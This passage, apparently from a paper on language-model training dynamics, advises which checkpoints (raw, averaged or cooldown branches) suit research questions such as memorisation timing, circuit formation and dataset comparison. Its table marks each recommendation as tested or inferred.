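A high learning rate makes a model change more in response to each batch, so a raw checkpoint may reproduce recent text better than a finished model would. An average of several checkpoints is unsuitable for dating when a model memorised a passage, because it can mix weights from before and after the model saw it. Averages are also unsuitable for dating changes in circuits. One head in Pythia-160M took on a role and lost it within 30 billion tokens, and an average of 15 checkpoints covers twice that. Raw checkpoints are better for dating such changes, but they can be poor evidence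 about which heads a finished model uses.

In the table, "tested" means that researchers compared the suggested checkpoint with finished models on that kind of measurement.

| Research question | Suitable checkpoint | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Order of stages | Closely spaced raw checkpoints from one run; for late stages, also cooldown branches from before and after the change | Inferred |
| Which dataset is better | Raw checkpoints of the same size at the same step | Tested up to 1B by Magnusson and colleagues |
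| Capability level | Cooldown branch; an average of nearby checkpoints for a rough estimate | Tested, mostly up to 2B |
| Fine-tuning behaviour | Full run, or a cooldown branch with the same kind of decay as the model of interest | Raw checkpoints did worse in Qi and colleagues' test at 1B; the branch is inferred |
| When a model memorises or forgets a passage | Raw checkpoints from before and after the passage | Inferred |
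| How much a finished model has memorised | Full run, or a cooldown branch on the original text in its original order | Inferred |
| When a circuit forms | Closely spaced raw checkpoints | Inferred |
| Which circuits a finished model uses | Full run, or a cooldown branch on unchanged data | Inferred |
| Changes during mid-training | Checkpoints and endpoint of one stage 2 run, with the other endpoints as a check | Inferred |
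| Behaviour of the released OLMo 2 7B | The released average | No substitute needed |
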